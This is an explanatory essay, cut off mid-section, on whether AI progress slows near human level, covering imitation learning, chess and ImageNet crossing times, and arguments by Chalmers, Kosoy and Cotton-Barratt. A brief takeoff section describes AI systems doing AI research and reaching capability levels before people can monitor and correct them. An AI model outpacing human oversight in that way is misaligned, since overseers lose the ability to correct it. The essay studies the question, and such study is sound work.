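# Does AI progress slow down at human level?

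## What is meant by human level, and what are the two views of it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire much of their ability from records of human activity. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text that people wrote, then improves by trial and error. On many tasks these systems have gone from far below human ability to the level of trained experts, and people who study AI disagree about what this implies for progress beyond that level. Some expect progress to slow near human ability, because a system that learns by copying people has less left to copy once it matches them. Others see human ability as one more point on the scale and expect no change in the rate of progress there.

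### Which humans?

"Human level" means performance equal to that of some human reference, so its meaning depends on which reference is chosen. Published definitions use different ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with human breadth of ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school and calculating what percentage of them a system outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The "Levels of AGI" scale, summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), uses skilled adults, with thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile and a top level above all humans.

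*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI to mean a system at the level of the median person. It reserves superintelligence for a much more capable system, one that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

"Human level" usually refers to the performance of a typical adult, a trained expert, the best individual or a team of experts. The human range on a task is the span from a beginner's performance to that of the best human. A system can fall at different points in this range on different tasks, and on a single task it can exceed one of the four reference levels but fall short of another.

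A mathematics competition from 2025 shows how. The research organisation Epoch AI brought about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts to MIT, split them into eight teams and gave each team four and a half hours and internet access for 23 problems from FrontierMath, a very hard benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average team solved 19% of the problems and OpenAI's model o4-mini solved 22%. No single team got beyond 26%, but the eight together solved about 35%, counting every problem that at least one of them solved. So the model was above the average expert team and below the eight teams put together, and it solved nothing that every team had missed. Epoch AI thought the combined score too generous to the humans, who in effect had eight tries against the model's one. It also thought that people might have done much better with more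 time. A human reference therefore includes conditions as well as people: hours, tools, number of attempts. (The scores themselves are history, since AI systems have become much better at mathematics.)

In forecasting, AI has reached different human benchmarks at different times. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in autumn 2025 the best language model tested by the Forecasting Research Institute had overtaken the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026, although the human forecasts dated from 2024 and the comparison relied on extrapolation. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that professional forecasters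 were still ahead of individual bots on a different leaderboard. Depending on the comparison, one could argue that AI forecasting reached human level in 2025, reached it in July 2026, or has not reached it yet.

### How a language model learns

Training runs through several stages, and the dispute depends on which of them copy people.

Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers a very large collection of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise a score, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives, averaged over the whole collection, as

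$$\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that came next in the text and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A model that gave $x_t$ a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 on it, and one that gave it 0.9 scores −0.11. The score depends only on this probability, so a true statement or a clever plan improves the score only if it makes the text easier to predict.

The pretrained model has learned to do many things but does few of them on request. Developers therefore train it on demonstrations, which are sample requests paired with good answers. The model learns to reproduce the answers token by token, much as it did with text in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the result as a model that "imitates human-written ideal responses".

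In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a second model that learns to predict human preferences from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. It can also come from tasks with checkable answers, which a program, a proof checker or a measurement can grade without human judgement, as when computer code is run against tests. For work on reasoning and on agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), developers often skip the preference step and go straight to checkable answers, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

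Pretraining and training on demonstrations are both imitation learning. The training signal, which marks one output as better than another, is closeness to an example. The examples come mostly from people, although a growing share is machine-written. Reinforcement learning from preferences is a mixed case, because people judge the outputs but a model can write something that no rater could have written, as long as raters recognise it as better. When answers can be checked automatically, the scoring doesn't involve human raters.

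Human text still affects where reinforcement learning starts, because it has shaped the model that makes the attempts. *What Broke & Why* states that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If a hundred attempts at a problem all fail and the checker gives no partial credit, training has nothing to strengthen.

Genewein and colleagues report that within about a year the later training stages, often with artificial reinforcement learning tasks, began to match and overtake pretraining in computing power used. Outsiders can inspect few of these pipelines in detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception because its developers published the data for every stage.

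### The two views

On the imitation view, AI has improved because each larger pretrained model has better approximated the text that people produce. A model drafts a contract as a lawyer would because that text includes lawyers' contracts. As the approximation improves, less remains to gain from improving it further, and the text contains hardly any work beyond what the best people can do. Rapid progress towards expert level is therefore weak evidence of rapid progress beyond it, because the gains from imitation shrink near that level. Superhuman AI is still possible on this view. A fast and tireless copy of an expert already beats the expert in some respects, and reinforcement learning or longer working time may increase ability further. But something other than imitation would have to drive that progress, and the earlier trend can't be used to predict how fast it would be.

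Genewein and colleagues discuss a related idea called the "abstraction barrier", which is that systems learning mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones. They treat it as an open possibility.

On the arbitrary-point view, AI progress may well slow somewhere for lack of data, money or ideas, but it would be a coincidence if that happened at human level. Neither the pretraining formula nor the method that adjusts the model includes a term for human ability. More computation and better algorithms reduce prediction error whether a model writes like a child or like a professor. Human ability at a task depends on evolution, schooling and working hours, which don't affect how hard the next step is for a machine. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the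 greatest chess player ever, but who is good at chess only in comparison with other people.

Genewein and colleagues are closer to this view. They think it unlikely that AI will plateau at or near human intelligence, and expect any limit to come from diminishing returns to computing power. But they add the condition "at least" when one considers collectives of AI systems. They concede a lot with this condition, because a single system could level off near the human range while a million copies of it, working together, went far beyond.

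Both sides can accept that the learning procedure does not depend on human ability and that most of the pretraining data comes from humans. They disagree about which of these facts determines how fast AI progresses near human level. They also disagree about how much the human data still matters, now that so much training no longer consists of copying it.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the best AI systems gain 10 points a year on a test where trained experts score 50. These numbers are made up, but they are enough to tell the possible outcomes apart.

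| Outcome | What happens at 50 points | Years from 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No visible effect | Gains continue at 10 points a year | 5 |
| One-off delay | Developers lose half a year while they set up a new training signal, then gains return to 10 a year | 5.5 |
| Bend | Gains fall to 4 points a year and stay there | 12.5 |
| Stall | Gains stop for six years | 11 if the old rate returns, otherwise unknown |

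A bend is a lasting fall in the rate of progress, though progress continues. A stall is a period with little or no progress. An imitation plateau is a stall caused by a method that can copy human ability but cannot extend it. A stall that ends with a return to the old rate looks like a long delay on a graph, and the boundary between the two is partly a matter of degree. But in a one-off delay, developers already have the replacement method and need time to put it to work, whereas in a stall they may still have to discover it.

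These outcomes do not correspond exactly to the two views. If reinforcement learning takes over before imitation weakens, the curve shows no visible effect even though the imitation view was right about pretraining. A bend at 50 points could also have a cause unrelated to people.

The choice of horizontal axis matters too. Progress can bend against time, against training computation or against money, and the three can disagree. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 11 times a year in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. (They round down to 10, and note that other estimates run higher.)

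Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year instead of 11, and yearly progress would drop by almost 40%. A graph of ability against time would show a clear bend, even though ability would still rise in a straight line against effective compute on a log scale. If this had happened as models reached expert level, the slowdown caused by flat spending would have looked like a limit of imitation.

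Progress can also slow relative to effective compute without slowing over time. The gain from each tenfold increase in effective compute might halve at human level just as AI systems that help with research make those increases come twice as fast. Developers may also keep progress steady over time by moving to a training method that costs far more for each gain, so that the change shows only in their spending. Effective compute is probably the best of the three axes for testing the imitation view, because that view concerns how much ability a given amount of training produces. People who have to prepare for the results will care more about progress over time. Whether the test scores on the vertical axis measure ability evenly is a separate problem.

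### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, and takeoff speed refers to how long this takes. Discussions of takeoff usually involve a feedback loop in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research, producing better AI systems that do even more of it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains this loop in simple terms. Both the start and end points of takeoff need to be specified, because the gap between the median adult and a system that outperforms an entire research field is much larger than the gap between the best individual and a system slightly better than that person.

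If progress slows near human level, there will be a period when AI is useful and people can still monitor it and correct mistakes. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* presents this situation as somewhat safer. Otherwise, AI will reach each further level of capability sooner, and people will be less prepared for it.

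## Is human level an arbitrary point on the scale of ability?

The view that human level is an arbitrary point is older than language models. Its best-known picture is in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. The essay describes two ways of drawing a scale of intelligence. The everyday drawing has the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, because those are the minds people deal with. Yudkowsky's drawing puts a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that runs far to the right. He writes that the distance from the idiot to Einstein is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and a chimp couldn't tell them apart. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected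 that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

Two further arguments support the idea that the scale of ability extends past human level. *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives physical reasons why human ability stops where it does, such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through the birth canal. Computers have neither limit. The other argument, which *How Smart Are Humans?* states and then questions, is that the gap between animals and people shows how wide the range of possible intelligence is, so it would be surprising if humans were at the top. Neither argument is evidence about how fast machines would improve beyond human level.

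The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the picture to predict how fast AI would progress. He wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the "train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" and was likely to "swoosh right by". He went further in a 2015 TED talk, which *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes at length. He said that AI would take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee and more again to reach that of the village idiot, but that "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the theoretical physicist.

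### A narrow range and a steady speed

The book claims that progress does not slow down as it passes human level. The talk adds that the human range is narrow, so AI crosses all of it in moments. Progress could cross a wide range without slowing down, or cross a narrow one quickly and then slow, so evidence for one claim may not support the other. If the human range is narrow, people get little warning between the first AI that can do a job badly and the first that does it better than anyone. Whether progress slows at the top of that range affects what happens after that.

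Whether the human range is narrow also depends on how ability is measured. When Yudkowsky's essay appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon pointed out in the comments that one could measure minds by the effort needed to design them or by what they can accomplish. The gap between chimps and humans is far larger than any gap between humans when measured by design effort, since evolution took far longer to produce it, but this is less obvious when measured by accomplishment. Yudkowsky agreed that these were different scales but doubted that they would diverge as much as the commenters thought.

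Even an agreed measurement may not settle which gap in ability is larger. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries a measure of brain size relative to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2).

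For predicting AI, the useful measure of the distance between two levels of ability is development effort, the work and computing needed to improve a machine from one to the other. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that this effort could be large even if only a few genetic tweaks separate Einstein from the village idiot. Harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, so people would differ in ability however hard the brain was to design. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to build, or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* gives an extreme example. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, yet AI surpassed the abilities of dead people years ago with no sign that it was about to surpass those of living people.

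That is a good reason not to infer that the range of human ability is narrow from the similarity of human brains, but evidence that the range is wide has to come from the machines.

### How long did programs take to cross the human range?

In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published short histories of five tasks. For each task, the group tried to find the year a program matched a human beginner, the year a program matched the best human it could find a record of, and how long any progress continued after that. The histories stop in 2020, so most of the figures for how long progress continued are minimums.

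| Task | Beginner | Best human | Years between | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | 13 years, to perfect play in 2007 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | at least 14 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | at least 3 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 20 | at least 2 years |
| ImageNet (naming objects in photographs) | 2012 | 2015 (trained labeller) | 3 | at least 5 years, but slower |

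The four games are hard to reconcile with a narrow human range. The first complete chess program already played at about the level of a human beginner, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Chess programs therefore spent almost no time below the human range and 49 years inside it, nearly the reverse of what Bostrom's talk describes. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports a similar pattern in poker, with 18 years between better-than-average play at limit Texas hold'em in 1997 and an unbeatable program in 2015.

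But a beginner at chess differs from a champion mainly in how much they have practiced, whereas Yudkowsky was comparing people's general intelligence. AI Impacts concedes that general intelligence may behave differently because training affects it less. How sudden progress looks also depends on which humans the programs are compared with. According to Slate Star Codex, no program had ever beaten a professional Go player in a fair game as of September 2015, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. This would have looked sudden to someone who followed only professional play, but someone who had followed Go programs since the 1980s would have seen thirty years of slow progress toward that level.

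ImageNet is the best evidence that the range of human ability is narrow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) reports error rates for people and programs given five guesses per photograph. Five untrained people had a median error of 19%, and a program reached 15.3% in 2012. The better of two trained labellers had an error rate of 5.1%, and a program reached 4.5% in 2015. Image classifiers took at least 14 years to catch up with untrained people, then three more to pass a trained one.

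The 2015 date is doubtful, though. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues) tested models against five trained people under a more careful grading scheme, and only the newest models of 2020 matched the best person. That would lengthen the time taken to cross the human range to eight years, which is still short compared with the time taken to reach it. Mice and chimps recognise objects but do not play chess, so a scale that starts with a mouse makes more sense for vision than for board games, although object recognition is only one task.

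The last column of the table is relevant to the other claim, that progress doesn't slow at the top. Go supports this claim well. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the crossing to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. In October its developer, DeepMind, revealed a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game, adds little evidence. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 in 2018 against a professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's standings, and that the comparison depends on whether the program may issue commands faster than a person can.

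Draughts and ImageNet pose a different problem because the best humans were already near the maximum. Perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) reports that the champion Marion Tinsley drew six games with the program Chinook in 1994 before he withdrew because of illness. On ImageNet, a program with a 4.5% error rate can gain only 4.5 more percentage points, and about 6% of the dataset's labels are wrong, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. Scores on such tasks will flatten close to the best human score whatever method the machine uses.

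The sample is also subject to a selection effect. AI Impacts could date only crossings that had happened, so its data omits tasks on which machines stalled within the human range. Self-driving cars were an example, according to a 2017 Slate Star Codex post. Arithmetic is missing too, because machines overtook people so completely that nobody holds contests in it. Including the missing tasks could raise or lower the average crossing time.

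### Did chess programs slow down at champion level?

Chess has the longest record and a scale with no obvious maximum near the best humans. Players receive Elo ratings, which are numbers that predict results. A player whose rating is $d$ points above the opponent's should score, on average,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players score 0.5 each, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. Beginners have about 800 points, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. If the best program's rating rises by the same number of points every year, each year's program beats the previous year's by the same margin.

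By AI Impacts' figures, chess programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best human, and if anything slightly faster afterwards. The best program was rated 800 in 1957, 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in July 2020. Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human in 2006, had 2851. The programs therefore gained about 43 points a year until 2006 and about 47 a year after that.

The 1957 rating is weak, because it comes from a graph in a popular book whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The two later figures both come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, which, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, starts with a program rated 1631 in 1984. The top rating rose by 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006 and by 47 a year after that, about a fifth more slowly. Three data points are too few to show whether the slowdown began at champion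 level. Even if the slowdown is real, it is mild and progress was far from stopping, since the formula gives the 2020 program an expected score of 98% against the 2006 one.

The slowdown looks larger if we date the crossing to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. *A closer look at chess scalings* gives 2900 as a rough guess for Deep Blue's rating. With that rating, progress was about 53 points a year before the crossing and 29 a year after it. But Deep Blue was a supercomputer and the programs on the Swedish list ran on home computers, so much of this apparent slowdown comes from switching to smaller machines. Home computers didn't catch up with Deep Blue until 2005 or 2006.

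All of these slopes are measured against time, and computing power grew enormously over the same decades. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* estimates that a modern iPhone does as much raw arithmetic as 3,000 copies of the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of 1976. Software improved too. *A closer look at chess scalings* finds that a much later program, Stockfish 8, could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer of 1997, nearly ten years before programs on home computers did.

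The same work also measured how much computing power alone improves play, by having Stockfish 8 play against itself with half the thinking time and repeatedly halving the time down to very little. Doubling the positions examined per move from 4,300 to 8,500 added 335 rating points, while the highest doubling, to 17.5 million, added 14. The average gain per doubling was 225 points between ratings of about 1900 and 2800, and 63 points between 2800 and 3300.

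Each doubling of computing power does bring a smaller gain in playing strength, and much of that decline happens near the level of the best humans. This looks like a coincidence, because the gains kept shrinking well above human level instead of settling at a new rate, and the decline came at different points for different programs. Stockfish 8's gain fell below 70 points per doubling at about 1 million positions a move, while Houdini 3's did so only above 4 million. Progress over time stayed fairly steady because developers made up for the shrinking gains with faster hardware and better programs.

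### Objections

One objection is that people may find it hard to build machines that exceed their own level. They improve a program by noticing its mistakes, and they may no longer recognise those mistakes once the program is better than they are. The expert systems of the 1980s, for example, clearly had this limit. Programmers collected rules from specialists and coded them by hand, so the systems contained only what a specialist could put into words. Chess programmers avoided this limit without being champions, because they could play two versions of a program against each other and keep the winner.

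The reply is weaker for tasks that have no clear measure of success, such as the result of a game. A committee judging business plans may not recognise one that is better than anything its members could have written. The general argument therefore has to assume that the method that reached human level can be extended beyond it, a condition the philosopher David Chalmers calls extendibility.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has suggested a more basic reason for a slowdown. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, quotes him as seeing mathematical reasons why AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall" because of exponentially growing complexity. Human intelligence may face the same limit, which might explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. If Bengio is right, human level would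 not be arbitrary, because brains and machines would stop near the same place for the same reason. Chess is a fair test of this idea, since the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move a player looks ahead. Extra computing improved chess programs less and less, but they still surpassed the best human by more than 600 rating points. Other tasks could have limits at different levels, and Bengio offered his idea only as a hypothesis.

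Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects to the left half of Yudkowsky's line. He argues that the difference in understanding and technology between chimps and modern humans is in an important sense "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated", citing symbolic language and the accumulation of inventions. People went from having neither to having both, and an AI that starts with both can't make that step again. This is a reason not to expect superhuman AI to be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimps. It doesn't imply a slowdown, because progress could continue steadily past human level without a second leap of that kind.

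Others reject the idea of a single line of ability. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether Einstein was 20% smarter than him, three times smarter or ten times smarter, and noted that any answer could be correct on some scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the futurist Ray Kurzweil's use of the term "narrow AI" for systems that perform a specific function at human level or better. Such systems rank below humans on a single line because they can do so few things, even though they may beat every human at that function.

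The same unevenness appears within a single task. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that people make mistakes on ImageNet by confusing similar dog breeds, while programs fail on pictures that require some understanding of context. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander accepts that "human-level" performance can be just an average of superhuman and subhuman parts, but finds it odd that the average falls within the human range so often.

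This objection is not a problem for chess ratings, because they measure only who wins at chess. It is more of a problem for a curve of general ability. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes on Bostrom's book point out that an AI at least as good as people at every skill would already be far better at many of them. Its skills would have passed human level in different years. If progress on each skill slowed as it passed human level, the average over all skills would slow gradually over those years, with no visible bend at human level. A smooth curve of general ability is therefore weaker evidence against a slowdown at human level than a smooth curve for a single skill.

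The most important objection for language models is that most of these game programs did not learn by copying people. The classic chess programs searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with formulas that programmers had written. They did not learn from human examples, so it didn't matter to their progress whether such examples became less useful at champion level. Their record is therefore good evidence that human level is not a barrier to machines in general, but very little evidence about machines that learn by imitation. AlphaGo and AlphaStar fall in between, since both started from human games and then improved by playing against themselves.

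Of the five tasks, ImageNet is the only one on which programs learned entirely from answers that people had supplied. It is also the only one on which AI Impacts recorded slower progress after programs passed human level, as the imitation view predicts. But progress on ImageNet would probably have slowed under any training method, because few errors were left to remove and many labels in the data were wrong.

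## Why might learning from human examples slow progress near human level?

Language models learn largely by copying people, unlike the classic chess programs. The argument that copying may stop working at human level is older than these models.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, asks when AI at the level of an average human would lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He calls a method of building AI extendible if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

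1. If people build human-level AI, they will build it by an extendible method.
2. If the method is extendible, people will be able to extend it soon afterwards.
3. Extending it will produce AI beyond the most intelligent human.
4. So human-level AI will soon lead to AI beyond the most intelligent human, unless something like a war or a ban prevents it.

The second and third premises follow almost directly from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Chalmers gives two examples of methods that may not be extendible. One is biological reproduction, which creates human-level intelligence, but having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. The other is brain emulation, or simulating a brain neuron by neuron on a computer. Beyond a certain accuracy, improving the emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the same mind.

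Chalmers doesn't think this would hold up progress for long. Emulated brains could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and researchers could modify them or study them to learn how thinking works. A method that can't be extended would then help people find one that can. This lets Chalmers weaken his first premise to say that human-level AI has to come either from an extendible method or from a method that soon leads to one. An opponent could still say that humans are near the limit of possible intelligence, or that we happen to be unable to create intelligence above our own level. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible but doesn't rule them out.

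By "soon" he means within decades, so his conclusion is compatible with a stall of ten years.

Chalmers counts machine learning as probably extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Language models are harder to classify, because in pretraining a better algorithm or a longer run brings the model closer to what people wrote. In this respect pretraining is more like brain emulation, and the speed of further progress depends on how quickly a human-level copy would help people find another method.

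### The imitation plateau

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has described how AI could get close to human level while still lacking something important that human intelligence has. Her argument uses realizability. A learning algorithm can represent only certain hypotheses about what it models, and a problem is realizable if one of them is true. For example, an algorithm that can represent only straight lines will never exactly fit a curve, however much data it gets. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines realizability in learning from an expert as the assumption that the learner can represent the expert's own way of choosing actions.

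The world is far more complicated than a human mind, since it contains billions of them. Kosoy suggests that, with enough computing power, a human mind becomes realizable while the world as a whole does not. An algorithm that works well only on realizable problems would then fail to learn about the world directly but could learn to imitate a person. People can reason about a world too complex for them to represent, and a good imitation of a person would do the same. Developers would have AI close to human level without having discovered what makes this kind of reasoning possible. They couldn't easily scale this AI up to superhuman level, because a larger learner would only imitate people better.

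Kosoy allows for some superhuman performance. Developers could run the imitation faster than a person thinks, remove some of the randomness in human behaviour, or simulate a person on a good day. But she expects a period in which AI automates much work while improving little, until researchers find the missing ingredients, perhaps with AI's help.

A respondent objected that amplification and distillation would end the plateau soon. In amplification, many copies of the model work together or for a long time to produce better answers than one copy could give quickly. In distillation, developers train a new model to give those better answers directly, and they can then repeat the process with the new model. The respondent thought that any model good enough to automate human jobs could also produce this training data, so the limits of existing human text would no longer matter.

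Kosoy replied that distillation can fail for the same reason that learning the world directly can. A large group of copies working for a long time is more complex than one person, so the new model may be unable to represent it. Developers could give the new model more computing power, but she thought they would gain no more from this than from running the original imitation faster. She also pointed out that an imitator can't tell which features of a line of thought help to reach the goal and which are incidental, such as the choice between two phrasings of the same idea. It therefore has to learn all of these features, which may be much harder than just reaching the goal.

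The respondent also argued that a plateau could last only if the imitations ran no faster than people, because faster ones would speed up research, including AI research. Kosoy agreed that the plateau could be "rather short", and added that training normally takes far more computing power than running a model, so the first human-level imitations would probably be fast.

She also suggested that a shortage of data might make the slowdown last. There may be enough text to imitate an average person but not a competent AI researcher, because there are far fewer such researchers. Imitating longer stretches of coherent thought may also require more data, because more outside events affect what a person writes over a longer period, and the learner needs more examples to average them out. If so, AI could automate many jobs made up of short tasks while AI research, which requires longer thought, remained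 too difficult.

Kosoy also assumes that a large enough learner could represent a human mind, including the way it learns. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes doubts that this is true of language models. When a person studies a subject for months, the connections in their brain change. A language model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after training. Imitation might therefore capture what a person knows at one time but not how they learn.

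Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication. For each token it writes, the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which Byrnes thinks is too few steps to build up the whole subject. He doesn't think notes would help, because the model would have to interpret those from scratch too. Nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it.

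In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, one commenter replied that a model's notes carry conclusions from its last layers back to its first. A model could write out an explanation of a concept and then build on it, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can easily use. Another commenter thought the limit came from the transformer, the standard design for language models, and would apply regardless of the training signal. If that is right, the limit is no reason to expect a slowdown at human level in particular. Byrnes warns against concluding from his argument that language models can't reach superintelligence.

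### The ideal predictor and the trainable one

In *On the future of language models*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) applies the imitation argument to language models. He distinguishes two predictors that real models approximate. The ideal predictor predicts from the true distribution of human writing, which includes what people would have written in slightly different worlds and in the near future. The trainable predictor is the best one developers could make from existing text with a network of realistic size and a large but finite amount of computing power, such as everything the world's computers could do in a year.

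The ideal predictor could be superhuman in some ways. To predict people perfectly, it would need models of them as rich as the people themselves, and it might contain more knowledge about the world than humanity has. But no real model can match it. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of predicting the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit number. The ideal predictor would probably get this right most of the time, but a trainable predictor would almost always get it wrong, because it can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes each token. It would also have difficulty with topics that people have rarely written about or have described badly.

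Real models are weaker than the trainable predictor. Cotton-Barratt compares them to a drunk version of it, which becomes more sober as the models are scaled up. In this view, OpenAI's language models improved rapidly from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) because they got better at approximating human writing. He thinks it would be a mistake in principle to extrapolate that trend far into the superhuman range, and he expects progress from this source to slow somewhere near the best human performance.

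He accepts that human level is an arbitrary point for some abilities. For example, a training process can keep getting better at learning a language from a given amount of text. But a model gets its knowledge of law and its ability to give strategic advice from the text itself, so he expects these to level off near the best human work.

A reader objected that a model that predicted human text perfectly would be superintelligent, and that the training data also includes the output of computer programs, which a model can't predict well without superhuman ability in some domains. Cotton-Barratt didn't deny that scaled-up language models could do superhuman things, but replied that the trend line from simply scaling them up breaks near human level, because the main source of improvement stops working. Developers then have to rely on other sources, such as training a model directly on success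 at a task and giving it more time to reflect, which "probably move a bit slower". He thinks this makes a takeoff lasting years more likely.

The word "probably" matters because the argument gives a reason why gains from imitation should shrink, but no comparable reason why whatever replaces imitation should be slower.

### What the prediction score rewards

Developers usually reverse the sign of the pretraining score and average it per token. The result is called the loss, and lower is better. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token in the data and $q$ is the model's distribution, the expected loss is

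$$L = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* calls it an irreducible floor.

According to the same 2026 paper, the floor equals the loss of the best possible predictor. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the data's distribution, including the mistakes in the data.

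Suppose people answering 17 × 24 write 408, which is correct, 80% of the time and 398 the rest of the time. A model that gives 80% probability to 408 and 20% to 398 has an expected loss of 0.50. A model that gives 99% to 408 and 1% to 398 has an expected loss of 0.93, even though it is much better at arithmetic. Training would push this second model back towards the human error rate. In real text, the context often shows who is writing, so a model can learn that textbooks contain fewer mistakes than forum posts, but it still learns the textbooks' error rate.

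Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give a bound that connects prediction to the quality of what a model writes. Let $r$ be any measure of quality between 0 and 1, such as whether a proof is correct. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p}[r] - D_H(q, p)$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how different two distributions are, here taken over whole passages. The model's average quality can fall below the human average by at most this distance. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so the model's average can't exceed the human average by more than this distance either. As imitation improves, the distance shrinks and the model's quality has to approach that of the people it imitates.

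This is the strongest mathematical support for the imitation view, but it applies only to the kind of text the model trained on and to the average quality of that text. It doesn't limit what developers can get by prompting the model in unusual ways or picking the best of many answers. Some critics also argue that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

We also can't tell from the bound how quickly the gap closes. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that the part of the loss above the estimated floor fell as a power law in computing power across several kinds of data. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore removes the same fraction of that part, so the absolute gains keep shrinking. But they don't suddenly shrink at human level, and equal falls in loss may not bring equal gains in ability.

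### Small mistakes over many steps

A model can also imitate people well at each step and still do badly at a long task. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how errors can compound when a learner's actions affect the situations it later faces. For example, a program that steers a car by copying a driver may drift slightly to one side, where the driver rarely went. It then has few examples to copy and makes further mistakes.

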